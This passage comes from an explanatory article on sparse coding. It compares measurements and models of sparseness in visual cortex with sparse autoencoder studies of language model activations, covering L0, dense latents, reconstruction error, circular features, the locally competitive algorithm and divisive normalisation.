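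The sparse coding model also gives no single value to compare measurements with, because its activity depends on the size of the dictionary, the noise and the weight the modeller gives to the penalty. The trained 1996 model had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 10.2 for Vinje and Gallant's largest movies and 3.0 for the 66 neurons that Lehky and colleagues analysed. These figures do not show that V1 is less sparse than the model, because the first describes signed weights, the second describes firing pooled over cells and images, and the third describes one small population's response to one image at a time.

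Relative comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. If researchers use the same measure and recording method under two conditions, they do not need to know the ideal value of sparseness to test whether it changes in the direction the theory predicts. For example, sparseness increases with larger images, which agrees with sparse coding. Berkes and colleagues compared younger with older ferrets and awake with anaesthetised rats, and in both cases sparseness changed in the opposite direction to their prediction.

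## Measurements of sparsity in language models

Researchers set L0 in different ways for different kinds of SAE. In a TopK SAE, L0 is the chosen value of $k$. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs. With ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (whose latents are active only above a learned threshold), the researcher adjusts the activity penalty until L0 is close to the desired value. An L0 of 50 is therefore no evidence that the language model uses about 50 features at a time, since the researcher could have trained an SAE on the same activations with an L0 of 20 or 200.

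Counting the language model's own active neurons would avoid this problem, but it would not test the claim about features. Under superposition, one feature can involve many neurons, so a few active features may activate most of the model's neurons. Researchers therefore have to fit a dictionary and look for a result of the fit that would have been different if the activations had no sparse structure.

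### What a reconstruction curve leaves open

The obvious candidate is how well the SAE reconstructs the activations at each L0. To see what this can and can't tell us, consider three made-up sets of activations with 100 dimensions:

- Sparse: each activation is the sum of 10 features out of a possible 100, all at right angles, with strengths of 1 or −1.
- Unstructured: each of the 100 components is an independent draw from the same normal distribution.
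- Low-dimensional: the components are again normal and independent, but ten of them carry 90% of the variance.

If we already know the right directions and rebuild each activation from its largest components, the explained variance is roughly:

| L0 | Sparse | Unstructured | Low-dimensional |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 81% |
| 10 | 100% | 43% | 91% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 95% |

These activations use the same ten directions on every input, which is a dense code in a small space. Someone who saw only the last column could mistake it for a sparse code, because ten components explain 91% of the variance. At an L0 of 5, the activations also appear sparser than the set that is actually sparse.

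So the curve needs to be reported with at least the same curve for control data that has the same variances and correlations but no sparse structure, and the fraction of inputs on which each latent is active. That fraction is 10% for every feature in the sparse set and close to 100% for the ten main directions in the low-dimensional set. The difference matters in practice because a few directions carry a large share of the variance in language models' activations.

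### An early attempt to measure sparsity

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to estimate the number of active features directly. They fitted a sparse coding model to activations, finding the weights step by step, and compared four measures of the result. The simplest is the number of non-zero weights, which counts a weight of 0.01 as much as a weight of 1. Another, the final loss, changes if all the activations are multiplied by a constant.

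The third measure divides the sum of the weights by the largest weight. For weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.01, it gives 2.51, while the simple count gives 4. The fourth, normalised loss, also charges for whatever the model fails to reconstruct:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i}{\lambda\,a_{\max}}$$

Here $a_i$ are the nonnegative weights, $a_{\max}$ is the largest weight, and each quantity is averaged over the data. If the reconstruction is perfect, this equals the third measure. Deng and colleagues found that a $\lambda$ of about $0.1\,a_{\max}$ worked best. A squared error of $0.1\,a_{\max}^2$ then counts as much as one extra feature at full strength.

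They tested the measures on synthetic activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features. The third and fourth measures followed the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off, so a reading near 20 could mean 20 active features or many more. Both also distinguished sparse data from three controls: normally distributed vectors, vectors with heavy-tailed lengths, and vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. The simple count overestimated the number of active features and could not reliably distinguish the heavy-tailed control from sparse data.

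The team then applied normalised loss to token embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. For models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 families, the values were much lower than for normally distributed vectors. In four small BERT models, every layer was sparse by this measure. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, lower in the middle layers and higher again in the last layers.

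This is better evidence than a low L0, because the result could have gone the other way. But the normal control had equal variance in every direction, so it resembles the unstructured set above, not the low-dimensional one. Activations with a few dominant directions might beat it without being sparse. Part of the trend across layers could also reflect the size of the activations. Within each model, the researchers used the same $\lambda$ for every layer, so layers with larger activations faced a relatively weaker penalty.

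### Errors caused by the wrong L0

More recent work suggests that an SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per input, also affects what the latents represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built synthetic activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others together. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features that tend to occur together, often with negative amounts of features that tend not to occur with them.

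When an SAE is allowed too few active latents, it reconstructs its input better if its latents mix features together. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers who compared the two in the standard way, by plotting error against L0, would therefore reject the SAE with the correct features.

Their two-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on 40%, and the remaining 20% are empty. Each feature has strength 1, and only one latent can be active. If the latents point along A and B, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent instead points along $0.6A+0.4B$, the average error falls to about 0.15. A dictionary with one latent for A and another for $A+B$ would reconstruct every input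 perfectly, but no latent would represent B by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. The proof covers a simplified SAE without offsets and predicts only positive mixing, so it does not fully explain the negative mixing in the experiments.

To find a suitable L0 for real models, the researchers measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents that share unwanted features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Performance at identifying known concepts, averaged over more than 100 tasks, also peaked near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0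 below 100.

The similarity curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, and the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary, so these results do not show that Gemma-2-2B represents 200 features per token. When the researchers used only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. They also suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents in Gemma-2-2B and too low for others.

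The most promising result for measurement is that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near 11 on the synthetic data over a wide range of penalty strengths. If L0 barely changes with the penalty, the data probably determine it. A similar plateau in a language model, at the same L0 for several dictionary sizes, would be much better evidence of sparsity than any single L0 value.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

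SAEs usually also learn some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers described several that recurred in SAEs for GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text. Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the researchers conjectured that these pairs were a symptom of poor optimisation.

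Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training produces dense latents by accident. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, dense latents appeared as before. The dense signal is therefore in the language model's activations.

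The opposite pairs arise because a latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely near zero, one of the two is almost always active. A single neuron can play a similar role to such a pair, as in the macaque neurons that fire above baseline for one feature and below it for another.

Sun and colleagues also identified what some dense latents do. Some track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text, and others track whether a token is a content word, such as a noun or a verb. In layer 25, 21 dense latents make the next token more or less likely to start with a particular letter. These are 20% of the dense latents in that layer, which implies a total of about 105. Since each dense latent is active on at least 10% of tokens, all of the layer's dense latents together contribute at least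 10 to L0.

Another group of latents seems to follow whatever the current text is about, so their meaning changes from one text to the next and a single label for any of them would be misleading. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one of a pair of these latents and asked a language model judge which latent the resulting text matched. For the most responsive pairs, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the judge had examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

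The removal experiment shows that the model has dense signals, but not that each dense latent matches one of them. Because dense latents are often active together, the SAE could cover the same directions with a different set of latents and reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features.

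### Structure in the reconstruction error

If an SAE captured all of a model's features and missed only random noise, its errors would be unpredictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear predictions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The original activation predicted 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

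A linearly predictable error means the SAE consistently leaves out part of certain directions. For example, if an SAE left out one fixed direction and reconstructed everything else exactly, its error would be perfectly linearly predictable. A larger dictionary might recover some of what is left out, and the linearly predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew.

The nonlinear part of the error was harder to reduce. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant at a given L0, even as the number of latents increased by orders of magnitude. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while those trained on the linear error left 54% of that error unexplained. The latents of the SAEs trained on the nonlinear error were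 also somewhat harder to label.

Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably does not consist mainly of sparse features the SAE has yet to learn. But the SAE could create some of this error itself, since its reconstruction predicts about half of it. The result therefore shows that this kind of sparse description is incomplete, but not what the model represents instead.

### Features with more than one dimension

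Some of the features that SAEs miss may not correspond to a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be split if they varied independently, but the position of a point on a circle cannot be split because its two coordinates constrain each other.

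"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible multidimensional features in GPT-2 by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions into 1,000 clusters and rebuilding the activations from one cluster at a time. Days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by a combined score for irreducibility.

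The team then tested whether larger models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In its early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle does not establish that a model can calculate with it. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and could not say whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

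L0 is hard to interpret when a model represents a feature as a circle. Suppose an SAE has four latents spaced evenly around the circle. With one active latent per input, it misses 18% of the activation's squared length on average, so it needs two for an accurate reconstruction. With 24 evenly spaced latents, one active latent misses only 0.6%. The wider dictionary therefore halves L0, from two to one, even though the model's representation hasn't changed.

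*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that ReLU SAEs do divide up a circle in this way, because it slightly lowers their loss. This could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one simulation, a single common manifold (a smooth shape such as a circle or a curved surface) took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. However, when the synthetic shapes also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real language models.

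*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold well. A small group of latents can cover the whole space that contains the manifold, or many latents can each respond to a small piece of the manifold. On synthetic mixtures of known shapes, small groups of latents recovered the shapes best under a TopK-style limit of about four active latents. With a lower limit, each shape broke up across unrelated groups, and with a higher one, many redundant latents were active at each point. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs in practice tend towards an untidy mixture of the two solutions, and low reconstruction error does not rule this out. The mixture might explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds.

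### Assumptions built into each kind of SAE

Hindupur and colleagues worked out the flat boundary of ReLU latents and the assumptions of other common sparse autoencoder variants. They also designed a new variant, SpaDE, which turns on the latents whose stored points are closest to the activation.

| SAE | A latent is active | Concepts it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
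| TopK | where it is among the $k$ most strongly driven | those that differ in direction and need about the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | near its stored point, relative to the other latents | those that are far enough apart |

One test of the flat-boundary assumption used clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. For a cluster that a line could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall). For a cluster close to the origin that no line could separate, their scores never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both clusters.

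In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters, and did well on nearly all of them. A TopK SAE with $k$ fixed at 20 would describe the two simplest clusters well and the rest poorly, although L0 would be the same for all five. BatchTopK partly avoids this problem because its $k$ is only an average across inputs.

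These experiments don't show that SpaDE is the best choice for language models. Each point belonged to only one cluster, whereas the argument for SAEs depends on many features being active at once. SpaDE also makes its own assumption about distance, and it can split concepts too finely.

### Comparing sparse and dense descriptions fairly

To claim that activations are sparse, researchers should show that a sparse description is better than alternatives that use the same number of bits. L0, the number of active latents, is a poor measure of description length because it doesn't include the bits needed to record which latents are active. Suppose that an SAE describes an activation with 50 of its 32,768 latents. Recording which 50 takes about 536 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 400. PCA uses the same directions for every input, so only the strengths need to be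 recorded, and 936 bits are enough for 117 components. The SAE should therefore be compared with 117 PCA components rather than 50.

The SAE's dictionary is also much larger, so the comparison should include the space needed to store it and use activations that neither method was trained on. Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues have used description length in a similar way to choose SAE settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this works only for SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it is hard to use for choosing L0.

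PCA is also too weak to be the only alternative tested against SAEs. One alternative, based on the dense latents, would add a small set of always-available directions to a sparse dictionary. Engels and colleagues propose a similar dense channel in their study of reconstruction error. Another, based on the circles, would use a dictionary of small groups, in which a whole plane counts as one unit. Researchers would need to tune each alternative as carefully as the SAE and compare them all on a measure that was not optimized in training, such as how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations. If a sparse dictionary with a dense channel did better than a purely sparse one of equal complexity, the accurate claim would be that the activations are partly sparse.

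## Competition between neurons in sparse coding models and in cortex

A dictionary gives sparse descriptions only if something selects a few of its elements for each input. In the sparse coding model of V1, competition between units selects them. If cortex works the same way, neurons should suppress one another in specific patterns. Physiologists can look for these patterns, which is a stricter test of the model than measuring sparseness, because activity can be sparse for other reasons, such as high firing thresholds.

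### The locally competitive algorithm

If all dictionary elements were at right angles, the best weight for each unit would depend only on its own element and the image. But some elements of an overcomplete dictionary must overlap, so an image that matches one of these also partly matches others. If every matching unit responded in full, they would describe the same part of the image several times. The best weight for one unit therefore depends on the weights of the others.

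The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, finds these weights with a network of simple units. It follows from the sparse coding objective with an absolute-value penalty. If weights cannot be negative, the objective is

$$E = \tfrac12\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i a_i\boldsymbol\phi_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image patch as a list of pixel values, and each element $\boldsymbol\phi_i$ has length 1. (The factor of ½ only simplifies the algebra.) A small increase in $a_i$ changes $E$ at the rate

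$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i} = -b_i + a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}a_j+\lambda$$

where $b_i=\boldsymbol\phi_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the match and $G_{ij}=\boldsymbol\phi_i\cdot\boldsymbol\phi_j$ the overlap, as in the 1996 model. At the minimum, this rate is zero for every active unit, so

$$a_i=b_i-\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}a_j-\lambda$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the best weight is zero. The LCA reaches this solution by giving each unit an internal state $u_i$, similar to a neuron's membrane potential:

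$$\tau\,\dot u_i=b_i-u_i-\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}a_j,\qquad a_i=\max(u_i-\lambda,\,0)$$

- The feedforward drive $b_i$ pushes the state up when the image matches the unit's element.
- The leak $-u_i$ pulls the state back towards zero.
- The threshold $\lambda$, which is the weight of the penalty in the objective, keeps the output at zero until the state exceeds it.
- The last term is inhibition. Each active unit suppresses the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their elements.
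- The time constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the state changes.

When the states stop changing, $u_i$ equals the drive minus the inhibition. Subtracting the threshold then gives the condition for the minimum of $E$. Units below threshold send no inhibition, and units whose elements overlap negatively excite each other.

### Explaining away

Suppose two elements overlap by 0.8, the input is exactly the first element, and the threshold is 0.1. The feedforward drives are 1 and 0.8. If each unit subtracts the threshold from its drive, the activities are 0.9 and 0.7. These activities describe the input poorly, with a squared error of about 0.39, because the second unit adds a pattern that the first has already covered.

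With competition, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. The second unit's state is then 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the final activities are 0.9 and 0. The squared error falls to 0.01, and the description uses one unit instead of two.

This is an example of explaining away, in which support for one possible cause of an input drops once another cause accounts for the input. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* (Chalk, Masset et al., 2017) illustrates this with a ringing sound that could come from a phone or a doorbell. If the phone is also vibrating, the ringing is much weaker evidence that someone is at the door.

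Competition can also leave several units active. If the input is the sum of the two overlapping elements, both units receive a drive of 1.8 and settle at about 0.94, close to the true value of 1. Thresholding alone would give 1.7 for each. So the LCA suppresses duplicate descriptions of the input, rather than every unit except the most strongly driven one.

### V1 effects in a single model

Many V1 cells respond in ways that a fixed receptive field followed by a threshold cannot explain. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding in a Dynamical System*, tested whether the LCA produces these effects without being designed to. They trained a four-times overcomplete dictionary on whitened natural scenes and included the negative of each element so that activities could stay positive. They then repeated published physiology experiments on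 72 model units whose receptive fields fitted well within the image patch.

All the main simulations used the same threshold and time constant. The dictionary also fixed the strength of every connection, since inhibition depends only on overlap. The model therefore had much less freedom than one that fits separate connections for each effect.

Some model units showed end-stopping, meaning their response to a bar fell when the bar extended beyond the receptive field. For one unit, Zhu and Rozell separated the feedforward drive from the inhibition. As the bar grew, the drive levelled off but the inhibition kept rising. Most of the inhibition came from units with overlapping receptive fields along the same line. These units described the longer bar better, so they suppressed the first unit by explaining away, as in the two-unit example.

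Units also showed surround suppression, in which the response to a patch of grating falls once the patch grows beyond a certain size. As in V1, the patch size that gave the strongest response was larger at low contrast (when light and dark stripes differ little). Zhu and Rozell suggest that competitors respond weakly at low contrast and so inhibit less. A grating around the receptive field suppressed the example unit most when the stripes were parallel to the unit's preferred orientation.

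The model's units also kept nearly the same orientation tuning width at different contrasts, as real cells do. A cell with a fixed receptive field and a fixed threshold would respond to a wider range of orientations at high contrast, because more of them could push it over the threshold. In the LCA, competitors that prefer other orientations also become more active at high contrast, so inhibition rises along with the drive.

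Finally, the model showed cross-orientation suppression, in which a neuron responds less to a grating at its preferred orientation when a second grating is added at right angles, even though both gratings lie inside the receptive field.

A model with enough units can usually supply one that resembles a published cell, so the population comparisons are more informative.

| Measure | V1 | Model |
|---|---:|---:|
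| Mean difference in suppression index between high and low contrast | 0.06 (macaque) | 0.02 |
| Mean expansion of receptive field at low contrast | 2.3 times (macaque) | 1.16 times |
| Median response with the most favourable surround, relative to none, at high contrast | 1.44 (macaque) | 1.15 |
| The same at low contrast | 1.71 (macaque) | 1.31 |
| Mean slope of orientation tuning width against contrast | 0.002 (ferret) | 0.032 |
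| Mean share of response left with a right-angled grating, low test contrast | 0.11 (cat) | 0.59 |
| The same at high test contrast | 0.71 (cat) | 0.95 |

The suppression index measures how much of its peak response a cell loses as the grating grows. Its distribution in the model also resembled data from cats, with many units barely suppressed and the rest spread fairly evenly across higher values. The model did worse on other comparisons. For example, its receptive fields expanded by only 16% at low contrast. Zhu and Rozell point out that the macaque study calculated size differently, and that in another study up to 40% of cat V1 neurons preferred the same bar length regardless of contrast.

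They also call the mismatch in cross-orientation suppression small, which seems generous. At low contrast, the second grating removed 89% of the average response in cats but 41% in the model. One likely reason for both mismatches is that responses in V1 level off as contrast increases, while those in the model keep rising.

The most important qualification is that the model fitted V1 better when it had not finished minimising the objective. Zhu and Rozell simulated a drifting grating as a series of still frames, each lasting about a thirtieth of a second, so the input changed before the network could settle. When they let it settle fully, far more units were completely suppressed than in V1.

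Zhu and Rozell conclude that the sparse coding objective is enough to produce the effects, but that realistic variation between cells also requires a network with biological time constants. That is plausible, since a real brain also has limited time, but it means the results support a combination of an objective, a network and a stopping time. Zhu and Rozell also found that different parameter values could reproduce findings from other laboratories that seemed to conflict with the main ones, and speculated that the values might correspond to different species or levels of anaesthesia. Unless someone measures that correspondence, the extra flexibility makes the model harder to refute.

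The model did make one prediction that it had not been selected for: units with larger receptive fields would be less suppressed by the surround. Zhu and Rozell knew of no experiment that had tested this directly, though two physiological studies supported it indirectly. The relationship could also be partly due to the small image patches, in which a large receptive field leaves little room for a surround.

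### Inhibition measured inside neurons

Vinje and Gallant found that surround suppression increases lifetime sparseness, but their electrodes recorded only spikes. A cell can fire less because it receives more inhibition or less excitation, and physiologists have to record the electrical potential inside the cell to tell which.

In 2010, Bilal Haider and colleagues showed paralysed, anaesthetised cats natural movies that covered either the classical receptive field alone or the surround as well. In pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of cortex, the wider movies increased the amplitude of inhibitory potentials by about 40% overall, according to the 2012 review *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*.

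This is what we would expect if inhibition within cortex causes the suppression. The review derives three further predictions. Inhibitory interneurons should fire more when a stimulus extends into the surround. They should also have larger receptive fields than the pyramidal cells they inhibit. Pyramidal cells near the edges of a large stimulus should fire more, because they would have to drive the interneurons.

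However, intracellular recordings by Ozeki and colleagues in 2009, which used gratings instead of natural movies, pointed to a different cause. As the gratings got larger, excitation and inhibition both fell, largely in balance. The different stimuli may explain the disagreement. Alternatively, extra inhibition may act first and reduce firing throughout the local network. Inhibition can then fall too, because the interneurons receive less excitation from pyramidal cells. Averaging over a whole stimulus would miss this sequence.

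Even a clear increase in inhibition is only partial evidence for sparse coding. The LCA requires neurons to inhibit each other in proportion to their overlap, so the strongest inhibition should come from neurons that could represent the same part of the image instead. Haider and colleagues measured the total inhibition that a cell received, which could equally have come from neurons with unrelated preferences.

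Mechanisms other than competition between neurons can also make responses to natural images sparse. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision and low noise in V1 neurons* (2013) describes intracellular recordings in which V1 cells fired more sparsely to a natural movie than to a drifting grating. The paper attributes sparse firing partly to suppressive interactions in V1, but also to spike generation and to the amplification of sudden changes before signals reach cortex. *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression* (Kremkow, Perrinet and colleagues, 2016) uses a model to study two properties of the pathway from the thalamus to cortex, neither of which requires cortical neurons to compete to best represent an image. One is that light and dark have opposite effects at each point in the receptive field, and the other is that synapses weaken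 rapidly with use.

The LCA's units also inhibit one another directly, whereas cortical pyramidal cells must do so through interneurons. Zhu and Rozell (2012), in *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties emerge from a sparse coding network*, reported that surround suppression and other effects also emerge in a network that includes inhibitory cells. Direct inhibition is therefore a simplification that the theory does not depend on. But anatomy is then a weaker test of the theory, since several different circuits could do the same computation.

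### Normalisation and predictive coding

Divisive normalisation, which Willmore and colleagues added to their learning rule, is an older explanation of many of the same effects. David Heeger proposed it in 1992 to account for nonlinear responses in cat V1. If $L_i$ is a unit's linear response to the image, its normalised response is

$$r_i=\frac{\gamma L_i^{\,n}}{\rho^n+\sum_k L_k^{\,n}}$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $n$ set the maximum response, the contrast at which responses start to level off, and the steepness of the curve. A second grating increases the divisor, which produces cross-orientation suppression. High contrast increases both the numerator and the divisor, so responses level off. The standard sparse coding model does not predict this leveling off.

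Predictive coding is a different proposal, in which higher stages predict the activity of lower ones and the lower stages send back only the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard showed in 1999 that a network of this kind produces end-stopping. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that a later version, PC/BC (predictive coding and biased competition), reproduces most of the effects they studied. They argue that their own model has the advantage of also matching the variety across cells, but it has that advantage partly because nobody had yet made the same population comparisons for PC/BC.

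The equations show why these explanations are hard to separate. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, compare the models mathematically. In a predictive coding network with two layers and linear predictions, the activities change as

$$\dot{\mathbf{a}}\propto\Phi^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{x}-\Phi\mathbf{a})-H(\mathbf{a})$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary elements, $\mathbf{x}-\Phi\mathbf{a}$ is the prediction error, and $H$ is the slope of the penalty on activity. Multiplying out the brackets gives $\Phi^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}-\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi\mathbf{a}-H(\mathbf{a})$. The first term is the feedforward drive, and $\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi$ contains the overlaps between elements, so this is the sparse coding equation again.

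With the same penalty and the same scaling of the weights, the two models are therefore identical, including their dynamics, but they suggest different circuits. One has lateral inhibition between units, while the other has separate neurons that compute the error and receive feedback. However many stimuli experimenters use, they cannot distinguish these circuits by recording only from the units that represent the image. They would have to look for the error neurons.

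The choice of penalty affects which receptive fields a model learns. Rao and Ballard penalised squared activity, and Lian and Burkitt report that a model with this penalty does not learn striped, Gabor-like receptive fields. In their simulations, a model with a penalty proportional to a power of activity learned such fields only when the exponent was at least 1 but less than 2.

Lian and Burkitt also show that sparse coding and normalisation can match exactly for a single neuron. For example, with $\gamma=3$, $\rho=2$ and $n=2$, an input of 10 gives a normalised response of about 2.88. A sparse coding unit settles where the slope of its penalty equals the difference between input and response, so it gives the same response if the slope at 2.88 is about 7.12. Repeating this for every input defines a penalty that reproduces the whole curve.

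This equivalence is easy to overinterpret, since it derives the penalty from the same curve that the model then explains. With several neurons, Lian and Burkitt could not find a general formula for the matching penalty, so they designed one that rises steeply at high activity. A network with this penalty learned striped receptive fields from natural images, and its responses levelled off as contrast increased. When they removed the penalty after training, the responses became linear. So sparse coding is compatible with contrast saturation but does not predict it, because the saturation comes from the penalty's shape, which the modeller chooses.

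### Experiments that could separate the models

Changing the contrast of a single image is a poor way to distinguish normalisation from the LCA. Lian and Burkitt show that normalisation then reduces to the same simple curve for each neuron, whatever the rest of the population does. Changing what the image contains is more useful, because the LCA suppresses some units much more selectively than normalisation does.

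We can show this by adding a third unit to the two-unit example. Its element is at right angles to the other two, and we add 0.3 of that element to the input. The table uses $\gamma=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and $n=2$ for normalisation.

| | Feedforward drive | Threshold only | Normalisation | LCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

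The LCA silences the second unit and keeps the third, although the second has a much stronger drive. Simple normalisation can never reverse their order, because it divides every response by the same number. An experimenter could therefore look for neurons that match an image well but fall silent while more weakly driven neurons stay active. The test would not rule out normalisation in which each neuron has its own divisor, with more weight on neurons with similar preferences, because this could also change the order. But that version already includes the selective competition that sparse coding predicts.

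Competition can also change the shape of a receptive field. Chalk and colleagues derive two forms of competition from different assumptions about noise. If the noise is the same at all signal strengths, neurons should subtract the input that other neurons predict. If the noise grows with the signal, as it does in sensory neurons, they should divide each input by its predicted value before adding the inputs.

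In the divisive model, a stimulus in the surround mainly suppresses responses to nearby parts of the receptive field. An overlapping grating shifts a neuron's tuning away from the grating's orientation, and physiologists have measured similar shifts in cat V1. The subtractive model that Chalk and colleagues use for comparison reduces the neuron's response without changing its preferred stimulus.

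A tuning shift would not rule out the LCA, even though the LCA's inhibition is subtractive. When only the second unit in the example is active, its response depends on its own element $\boldsymbol\phi_2$. When both units are active, solving the two equations shows that the second unit's response depends on $\boldsymbol\phi_2-0.8\,\boldsymbol\phi_1$ instead. The threshold makes the set of active competitors depend on the image, so each unit's receptive field also depends on the image.

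Sparse coding models can also be tested on the connections between neurons, and here prediction of future input is a serious rival to sparse coding. Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next frame of natural movies, 40 milliseconds ahead. They also trained the same network to reconstruct the current frame with a penalty on activity, which made it a sparse autoencoder. The pattern of connections in the predictive network had an average correlation of 0.68 with published data from mouse V1, compared with 0.25 for the sparse autoencoder.

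The networks differed much less in how well they predicted the responses of 739 mouse V1 neurons to movies. The predictive network scored 0.242 and the sparse autoencoder 0.206 on a measure of correlation that allows for noise in the recordings. A network trained to remove noise from the current frame scored 0.222, which was not significantly worse than the predictive network. Models that predict responses about equally well can therefore imply different circuits.

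This is good evidence against the sparse autoencoder as a model of mouse V1 connections, but weaker evidence against competition. In this design, recurrent signals arrive one frame late, so units cannot compete repeatedly over the same frame, as they do in the LCA. The researchers also had no objective way to choose the strength of the activity penalty, and picked the settings that gave the most realistic receptive fields. They cite other sparse coding networks that reproduce one well-known pattern in mouse V1, where excitatory neurons with similar orientation preferences tend to connect.

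The inhibitory connections are a more direct problem for the LCA. If inhibition depends on overlap, interneurons should mainly suppress cells with preferences similar to those of the cells that drive them. But Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues note that inhibitory neurons in mouse V1 have only weakly similar tuning to their targets, and their predictive network has the same property. Weakly tuned inhibition fits a general divisor better than selective competition. However, orientation is only a rough guide to overlap, because two cells with the same preferred orientation may have their stripes in different places and hardly overlap.

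Adding predictive feedback to a sparse coding model can reduce sparseness rather than increase it. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2019) modelled V1 and the next visual area, V2, with sparse coding within each area and predictive feedback between them. Turning on the feedback increased the percentage of active V1 units by 8.7% for natural images and 4.7% for faces. Units within V1 compete in the model, but signals from V2 also support units that fit a larger contour. A rise in V1 activity would therefore not show that competition was absent.

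### The time course of responses

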